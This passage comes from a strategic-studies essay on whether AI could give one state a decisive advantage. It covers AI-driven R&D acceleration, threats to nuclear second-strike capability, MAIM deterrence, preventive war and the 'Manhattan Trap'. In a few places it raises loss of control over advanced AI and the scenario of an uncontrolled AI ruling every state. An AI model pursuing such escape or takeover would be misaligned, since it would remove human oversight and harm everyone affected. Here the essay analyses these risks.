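These ratios are small, and the large numbers in the last column of the table require growth to speed up. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI was already driving its own progress fast enough for that. Developers' research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch index. For AI to sustain this progress without more people or chips, those 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by about 2.7 as well, which means each point must add about 15 per cent.

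To estimate how much each point adds, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The paper says the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. Total research effort also rises by less than engineering productivity, because research needs experiments and chips as well.

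The calculation is rough, and 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each of those points would already have reached the threshold. The authors expect the figure to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which buys more chips to train even better ones. This loop would make acceleration easier to sustain.

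The straight line in the Epoch AI index supports the calculation, since it would bend upwards if progress were accelerating strongly. Even this steady progress has depended on large yearly increases in researchers and chips, and Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue if that growth stopped. On the evidence up to September 2026, AI has sped up its own development but has not made the acceleration self-sustaining. A forecast of a decisive lead within a few years therefore depends on a change that nobody has yet observed.

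### What could close the gap

Even a successful runaway might not produce a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds it plausible that very advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals slightly behind. On the paper's numbered scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race to AGI, according to the paper, seem to expect instead that at some point a lead of a single level will be decisive. Nobody knows how many levels ahead a state would need to be, and a follower covers the present gap within a year.

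They add that it may be harder to stay ahead than to catch up. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns to the leader, while the follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. The follower can also steal the leader's models. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the best efforts of a powerful state. A rival that stole each new model soon after it was finished would be behind only by the time the theft took. It would still need chips to run what it stole, so theft would help China much more than a country with no large data centres. A rival that fell behind could also be tempted to sabotage the leader.

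A reply to Davidson in the forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that stealing the leader's secrets would become harder just when it mattered most. Once AI systems had replaced the human researchers, no person would know the important secrets, so foreign intelligence services would have nobody to recruit. The leader's AI would also defend its computers better. The reply concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. The claim about theft is plausible for human spies, but for hacking it assumes that AI helps defence more than attack, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as unknown.

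Physical shortages could hold back the leader itself. Some improvements in algorithms work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only to the limit that existing chips can support, and progress then stops until more chips arrive. Progress can also stall when AI improves one part of the work and leaves another untouched. If two processes each use half of a developer's computing power and AI eliminates one's share, total use falls by only half. Chips also need electricity and buildings, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

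Any early acceleration would probably be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A country could advance quickly in these while making slow progress in building aircraft or organising an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar view from Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier technologies that military strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced slowly, so a lead in software might take years to become a lead in drones or missiles. A lead in cyber operations could matter sooner, because such operations need no factories.

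Finally, the leader would have to keep control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a runaway makes keeping control less likely, because it leaves little time to test each new system before the next one replaces it. A government that slowed down to run those tests would give its rivals time to catch up.

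## Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

Even a state that had outgrown the rest of the world could not safely conquer a nuclear power unless it could also prevent retaliation. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country that small would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Nuclear weapons changed this, Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), because a nuclear missile can destroy an enemy's city without anyone first defeating the enemy's army. A country therefore no longer needs a large army, or the economy to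 pay for one, to make invasion too dangerous.

### Why a few surviving warheads can deter

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. This depends on how many weapons would survive and reach their targets, which may be far fewer than the state owns. Some governments protect their weapons in several ways so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies entirely on submarines. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose its largest cities.

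Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads it takes to deter an attack. According to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, an attacker who destroyed 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would gain nothing useful, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker's country. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Their view has long guided American policy, though it has less support among academics. A government willing to risk losing two cities would therefore need much less from AI than one unwilling to risk losing any.

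Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The militarily weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize and so accepts more risk. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to take it over, so nuclear weapons protect a state better against conquest than in disputes over minor interests.

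### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

Before the present boom in AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they wrote that states protect their nuclear weapons largely by hardening and hiding them, and that both defenses against counterforce (attacks on those weapons) were weakening. Computers had made missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, and better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning in 2023.

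In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages a state might gain from AI: "subnuclear dominance", in which it can subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", in which it escapes deterrence and has its rivals at its mercy. A monopoly might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, from AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or from a missile defence that stops every warhead. They do not estimate how likely any of these is. They also expect superintelligence to speed up military invention, so that its sole owner might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

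### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds background noise. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources, including sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite images of surface wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes a hypothetical system with a large constellation of radar satellites and others that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would find submarines only intermittently and that underwater drones would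 have to follow them. Current drones have little endurance and can hardly communicate without being detected. An attacker would need an enormous number of them, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them.

The countermeasures are cheap by comparison. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam the attacker's sensors, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

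Mobile launchers look like an easier target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for the launcher trucks, whose shape and speed are well known. It would not have to find each truck exactly, because narrowing the area where a truck might be would let an attacker bombard the whole area with fewer warheads. Even without good AI, the launchers' owner could respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster between hiding places, or moving at night and under cloud.

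AI could also improve the deception itself. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that hides weapons better than it finds them. Hendrycks and his co-authors list the same machine among the inventions that might help one state dominate. Geist also argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be a problem that no computer can solve. Winter-Levy is reluctant to make so strong a claim.

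The Cold War record gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy its whole arsenal at once.

### Intercepting what is launched

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit those that carry warheads. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could predict a missile's path more accurately, help design lighter interceptors, and learn to tell warheads from decoys. But it would need data on enemy decoys to learn that, and the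 enemy has good reason to hide the data or falsify it during missile tests.

An attacked state can overwhelm the defence with cheap decoys or use missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It can also retaliate without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a state might hide small bombs in an enemy's cities in advance, since smugglers already bring in large amounts of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

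Pimpale thinks AI could make it cheaper to stop a missile than to build one. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender always has to spend more than the attacker. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, interceptors might cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The state leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

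But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, while his illustration depends on a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the rival could still add decoys for much less.

Even the tenfold saving is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and overheads. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall to roughly a third to a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and launching, including welding, materials and bought-in parts. Pimpale argues that the parts are expensive largely because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is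 facing, can cost over $100,000 although its hardware may be worth only a few thousand. He may be right about such parts, but the forecast also requires that the rival's own AI bring it no similar savings.

### Disrupting command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors that detect an attack, the arrangements by which leaders decide how to respond, and the networks that carry their orders. The American version has more than 150 separate systems. An attacker who disabled these systems might prevent retaliation without finding the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and also the hardest to assess. He thinks these networks almost certainly have flaws, but they also have defences, and their owners can patch the flaws they find.

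Hackers cannot reach some parts of the network. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Governments can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. An intruder would also need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a government that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

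Hacking would usually delay retaliation rather than prevent it, since the weapons would remain. The attacker would still have to destroy them before their owner restored contact. A state can also arrange for its forces to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. Such arrangements cost little, but they increase the danger of a launch by mistake.

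### How reliable the attack would have to be

Suppose that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of a state's 100 warheads, whether by destroying it on the ground or by intercepting it in flight, and that the outcomes are independent. On average, one warhead gets through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To bring this below 5 per cent, the attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, which means letting through one in 2,000 instead of one in 100. To stay below 5 per cent against 1,000 warheads, it can let through only about one in 20,000.

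In the earlier example, state A preferred attacking to an equal union when q, the chance of retaliation, was below about 18 per cent. To get q that low against 100 warheads, A would need to stop each one with a probability of 0.998.

No single method has to be this good, because the methods can be combined. Suppose a first strike destroys 98 per cent of the warheads and a missile defence stops 97.5 per cent of the rest. The share that gets through is 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A defence that a full barrage would overwhelm may also be able to stop the few warheads that survive a first strike. Fearon mostly assesses the methods one at a time, as do Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but showing that each method would be imperfect does not show that the combination would fail.

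The calculation so far treats the warheads as independent, but all the warheads on one submarine survive or sink together. The table keeps the attacker's chance of stopping any given warhead at 99 per cent and changes only how the warheads are grouped.

| How the 100 warheads are grouped | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number that arrive if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
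| Each independent of the rest | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Four submarines with 25 each | 1 | 4% | 25 |
| All in one group | 1 | 1% | 100 |

Grouping nuclear weapons together makes it easier for an attacker to avoid all retaliation, but it makes any retaliation that does come far worse. The owner's best protection is to keep the weapons in different kinds of places, since a method that finds submarines will not also find trucks and buried bombs.

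Linked failures can also hurt the attacker, because its own methods may share a flaw. Suppose the attacker believes it can stop each of 100 warheads with a probability of 0.9995, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that at least one arrives. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI has been tracking decoys and the true probability is only 0.9, the chance that at least one arrives rises to about 14 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the possible tracking error, so better missiles would hardly reduce it.

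### Having the advantage and knowing it

An attacker can't remove the doubt about whether a disarming strike would work by rehearsing it. Engineers can improve a national air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to stop it. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance that thousands of uncertain steps, never tried together, would work together. Simulations would rest on assumptions about the enemy that the attacker could not check. Malware is no easier to test, because trying it on the real network could look like the start of an attack.

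A state could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons and rated the list as completely certain. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders might also refuse on moral grounds, and the United States did not use its early atomic monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

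The opposite error is more dangerous, since a state that wrongly believed it had the advantage might attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can really do. The weaker side would also be unsure whether its weapons would survive an attack, so a threat might frighten it into giving way even if the attack would have failed.

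These doubts would matter most if AI advanced quickly. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether a leader can turn progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals could see a missile defence or a large satellite constellation under construction and would have years to respond. But they might not notice that new software had found their launchers in data the leader already had. A sudden advantage is therefore more likely to come from better analysis than from new hardware. Even then, the leader's armed forces would need time to test the new system and change their plans around it, and they would already need weapons in place to strike the launchers.

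### Pressure that never provokes a launch

A leading state could also leave its rivals' arsenals alone and coerce them by other means, such as withholding a trade deal or cutting off their electricity. Launching nuclear weapons would be a poor response to such pressure, because attacking a stronger nuclear power is close to suicide.

One such means is economic dependence. If a country's hospitals, banks and factories ran on another country's AI, the supplier could threaten to switch it off. Winter-Levy doubts that this would achieve much against a nuclear power, because sanctions, propaganda and cyber operations have had very mixed results against such states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still struggles to change Russian policy on matters Russia considers vital. But Russia can function without American machines, so its case is weaker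 evidence about a country that could not function without its rival's AI. Such a country would, however, have had time to see the danger and pay for its own system.

The leader could also offer trade or technology in exchange for gradual disarmament. If the leader could stop each warhead with 99 per cent probability, a rival with 200 warheads would have an 87 per cent chance of landing at least one. The chance would be 63 per cent with 100 warheads, 39 per cent with 50 and 10 per cent with ten. Resisting any single cut would not be worth a nuclear war, but together the cuts would leave the rival almost defenceless. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for money and security assurances, although it had never had full control of them. A government that understood where the cuts were leading could still refuse the next one.

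Cyber intrusion also has the advantage that the victim may not know who is responsible. The subnuclear weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include an AI system that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It is uncertain whether the victim would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because governments do not always act on the red lines they announce. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine nevertheless used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers in Operation Spider's Web, which showed that a state can damage part of a nuclear arsenal without suffering nuclear retaliation. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the attack as part of a wider failure of deterrence, but that conclusion is too broad, because Ukraine was not trying to conquer Russia and most of Russia's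 nuclear forces remained.

Staying below the nuclear threshold also carries risks. *Revisiting the Stability–Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* disputes the idea that a nuclear stalemate reliably keeps smaller conflicts from escalating, and argues that low-level aggression between nuclear powers makes an unintended nuclear detonation more likely.

These methods are better suited to hegemony than to conquest. They might win concessions on trade or foreign policy from a nuclear power, but its government could still threaten a nuclear attack if it faced removal. The great majority of states have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against them. Unless a nuclear power protected them, the leading state might conquer them without removing the threat of nuclear retaliation. It would then rule much of the world but remain in anarchy with the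 other nuclear powers.

### The limits of human foresight

Fearon complains that arguments about AGI can turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they play. If a government isolates its command network, someone can reply that perhaps AI will brainwash the operators. If it smuggles bombs past a missile shield, the reply can be that perhaps AI will catch every smuggler. He argues that if people can assume any capability they like, no policy can protect anyone. Racing to build AGI first would not make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He therefore looks for things that AI could not do, such as travel faster than light or foresee an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private.

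Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that people can judge these limits. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be "like gorillas pondering how they might be defeated by human beings". Gorillas could not predict a rifle from the dangers they know, and people might likewise fail to predict the means a superintelligence would use.

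The comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's countermeasures as conclusive. They are designed against methods that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find others. But the comparison gives no way to estimate how likely this is or when it might happen. It also leaves open which side would benefit, since unforeseen inventions could hide weapons as well as find them, and a rival a few months behind might have its own superintelligence. The attacking government still couldn't know that its attack would succeed. Its leaders would be in the gorillas' position too, because they would be risking their cities on a plan that none of their generals could check.

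Rendall and colleagues think the real question in such a world is whether people would still control the AI. If not, the AI might end interstate anarchy by ruling every state, including the one that built it.

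## What rivals would do before the advantage was complete

A rival that expected another state to build a missile shield or a far better AI could act before it was finished. Suppose state A is pulling ahead, and state B can still retaliate but expects to lose that ability within a few years. B could steal A's technology, look for allies, sabotage A's project, attack it openly, submit, or offer a bargain. Some of these responses would keep the two states vulnerable to each other, which Deudney's union depends on. Others would at best postpone B's defeat.

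### Theft, alliance and submission

If B can steal A's models and has the chips to run them, it stays close behind and the two states remain vulnerable to each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this leaves A with a dilemma. If its secrets leak, as those of the American atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union, A's work partly benefits B. If A stops the leaks, B loses a fairly peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Strict security also concentrates the work in fewer places, where a single strike could destroy more of it.

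B could instead pool its chips, money and weapons with other states that fear A. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage only if it can defeat every plausible coalition. That is harder than defeating B alone. An alliance would restore mutual vulnerability if it had a surviving nuclear force that protected all its members, or if it controlled something A could not soon replace, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. But A could offer each member a separate deal, and members that expected the alliance to fail would want to settle early.

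To submit, B need only prefer A's terms to the alternatives, though submitting would leave A's advantage in place. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that rivals would acquiesce. Their view is plausible for China or Russia, but a country with no nuclear weapons and no large AI industry might have no better choice. A government might also give way if it thought that resisting endangered everyone. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk an atomic test igniting the atmosphere and ending mankind. They call this an extreme position, and their argument doesn't require governments to share it.

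### When a preventive attack would pay

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (RAND, 2025), Burdette and Demelash examined whether AGI could cause such a war. After analysing three scenarios, they judged the probability to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

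A simple calculation shows why attacking a nuclear power is usually not worth the risk. Suppose that losing its independence would do B 100 units of harm, that a strike on A's data centres has a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger, and that the resulting war would do B 10 units of harm on average. The strike is worthwhile only if B puts the chance of losing its independence above 20 per cent. If the risk of nuclear escalation raises the average harm from war to 20 units, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. If the average harm is above 50 units, B should not attack even if it is certain to be subjugated otherwise, because a strike that fails half the time would prevent only 50 units of harm on average.

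B's estimate also has to combine several probabilities. B might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 60 per cent chance that A would gain it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that A would then use it to end B's independence. The product is 12 per cent, below even the lower threshold. If B became sure that the advantage was possible and that A would gain it, its estimate would jump to 40 per cent.

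Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore change the forecast quickly. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND study that explaining to policymakers how powerful AGI might be could make them readier to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may add to the pressure for preventive action, or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

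B would also be more likely to attack if it expected its losses to be small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use cyber operations or conventional weapons and expect the war to stay limited. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The players did not face the consequences of a real war, so the game is weak evidence of how often governments would take that risk.

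The higher risk of an attack to preserve a monopoly fits the earlier example of a leading state whose advantage is shrinking. Such a state could use its AI to plan the attack and weaken the response, so it might expect smaller losses than an attacker that was behind in AI. It would also know that AGI was possible, because it had already built it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

B might only need to threaten an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a standoff in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They compare this with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state could disable the other's AI project,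 so neither could build a system that protected its own population from retaliation.

The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a red line. He expects such an effort to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests this proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The forbidden result must be impossible to reach without crossing the red line. Rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and they must have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the expected gain, and the government under threat must respond to costs and benefits.

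He thinks the proposed line fails the first tests. Automation increases gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time research is fully automated, rivals may have very little time left to act. Moving the line back to dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking, wouldn't easily solve this, because even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

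Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's critique calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know that a rival has crossed the line, and it can't credibly threaten punishment until it knows. The state could threaten other targets until the rival opened its laboratories, but that would be blackmail over an unconfirmed danger.

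Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. If the prize is world dominance, a delay may not deter anyone. B would then have to threaten punishment far beyond the AI project, which would make general war more likely.

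Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy are also critics. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* groups the objections from that institute, MIRI and RAND under poor observability, unclear red lines, escalation, and the differences between AI and nuclear deterrence. For example, nuclear retaliation follows an attack the victim can hardly miss, and it hurts the attacker whatever the attack achieved. A strike to maim an AI project, however, has to come before the danger is clear, and it fails if the project survives.

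Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess the same analogy with mutual assured destruction. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose an alternative in which the United States would make itself more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. If B followed similar advice, it could preserve its ability to retaliate without interfering with A's data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

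Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful task is to make the standoff more stable. That answers the charge that MAIM creates a new danger, but it doesn't make red lines visible. In its critique, MIRI agrees that states won't remain passive, and proposes earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would make the threat more credible, but it would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

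### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an American crash programme to build superintelligence assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect a race to build superintelligence to be disastrous.

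If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the system could defeat every army on Earth, losing control of it would be fatal to the country that built it. The system would also have to improve very fast to get ahead of all rivals, which would make losing control more likely. And if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup easier and leave liberal democracy dependent on their goodwill.

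They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should hold back whenever p is above one in nine, so even rough verification would be enough.

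Much depends on the value of 2 for racing alone. The table changes that number and leaves the rest as they are.

| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No probability is high enough |

Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the real race could be one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race and finds that they could make cooperation possible. Both results can hold because the kind of game depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be.

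### If leaders doubt the assumptions

A president who is confident of controlling the system and expects China to complain but not attack might value winning at far more than 10. The danger to democracy may not restrain that president either, since a ruler who expects to control the system loses nothing personally when power is concentrated. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows that even a sober government might race. If it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 per cent chance that China would otherwise build one, and considered both outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead.

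Doubts about the decisive advantage also weaken the argument. If both governments put the chance of such an advantage at 10 per cent, each might fund a large project as insurance while thinking the other's project too uncertain to be worth a war. Companies would also keep improving AI for profit. The race could then continue for years without provoking an attack. If evidence of a decisive advantage appeared late, leaders would become alarmed with little time left to negotiate.

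Katzke and Futerman also dismiss the possibility that China would fail to notice the danger, because the United States would then have no rival to race against. This reasoning holds only if the American motive is purely defensive. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would have most reason to race when its rival wasn't paying attention. Their argument is therefore strong against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive and want it only for defense, but much weaker against leaders who are unsure or ambitious.

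### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The leader could lower the risk of attack by changing what its rivals expect it to do with an advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. The United States would have to overcome the commitment problem, because a country that AI had made overwhelmingly strong could withstand most penalties for breaking its promises, and its leaders might change.

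In their formal model, a promise backed by a penalty holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. In the earlier example, sole rule was worth 100 to A and an equal union 45. Once B could no longer retaliate, A would prefer the union only if the penalty for breaking its promise exceeded 55. Damage to A's reputation is unlikely to be enough. Spending heavily on gestures of goodwill beforehand is no better, because an aggressive government would willingly spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

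Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that govern how their AI behaves, and Congress could require a say before any first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition.

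One of their more speculative proposals is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked, which would restore some mutual vulnerability, provided that the chips remained valuable and American forces couldn't recover them first. Another is for weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to verify that nobody could trick or alter these weapons, and that America had no large arsenal without the same limits.

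None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. But rivals will probably be less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. In the calculation above, suppose B puts the first two probabilities at 80 per cent each and the chance that A would trample it at 40 per cent. B's estimate is then about 26 per cent, enough to justify an attack if the threshold is 20. A can prevent the attack by lowering the 40 per cent to about 30, even if B never comes to trust it.

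### War, hegemony or a bargain

War is most likely at this stage if B believes that time is short, that A would trample it, and that a limited strike would work. War is also possible if A has the advantage and sees B about to catch up. Hegemony is more likely if the advantage arrives before B notices, or if B can only delay it and prefers poor terms to a nuclear war. States without nuclear weapons could accept such terms much earlier than China or Russia.

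A bargain between near-equals requires B to keep leverage that A cannot soon remove, such as a nuclear force that would survive an attack or an AI programme close behind A's. Each side also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its word. The best time to negotiate is probably early, while neither side is sure who will win and B still has something to offer. These conditions partly hold in 2026, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones and both countries' nuclear forces are still hard to destroy. For now, theft and limited sabotage therefore seem more likely responses than preventive war.

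Even a successful bargain might do no more than limit AI. The two states could still destroy each other and would still have no common government, the situation Deudney considers intolerable.

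## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No other period comes as close to the one-sided vulnerability in the example of states A and B, because American bombers could destroy Soviet cities and the Soviet Union had no comparable weapon. People publicly proposed both union and dominance in this period. The American government offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, while a few prominent writers wanted the United States to use the bomb to bring the world under one government.

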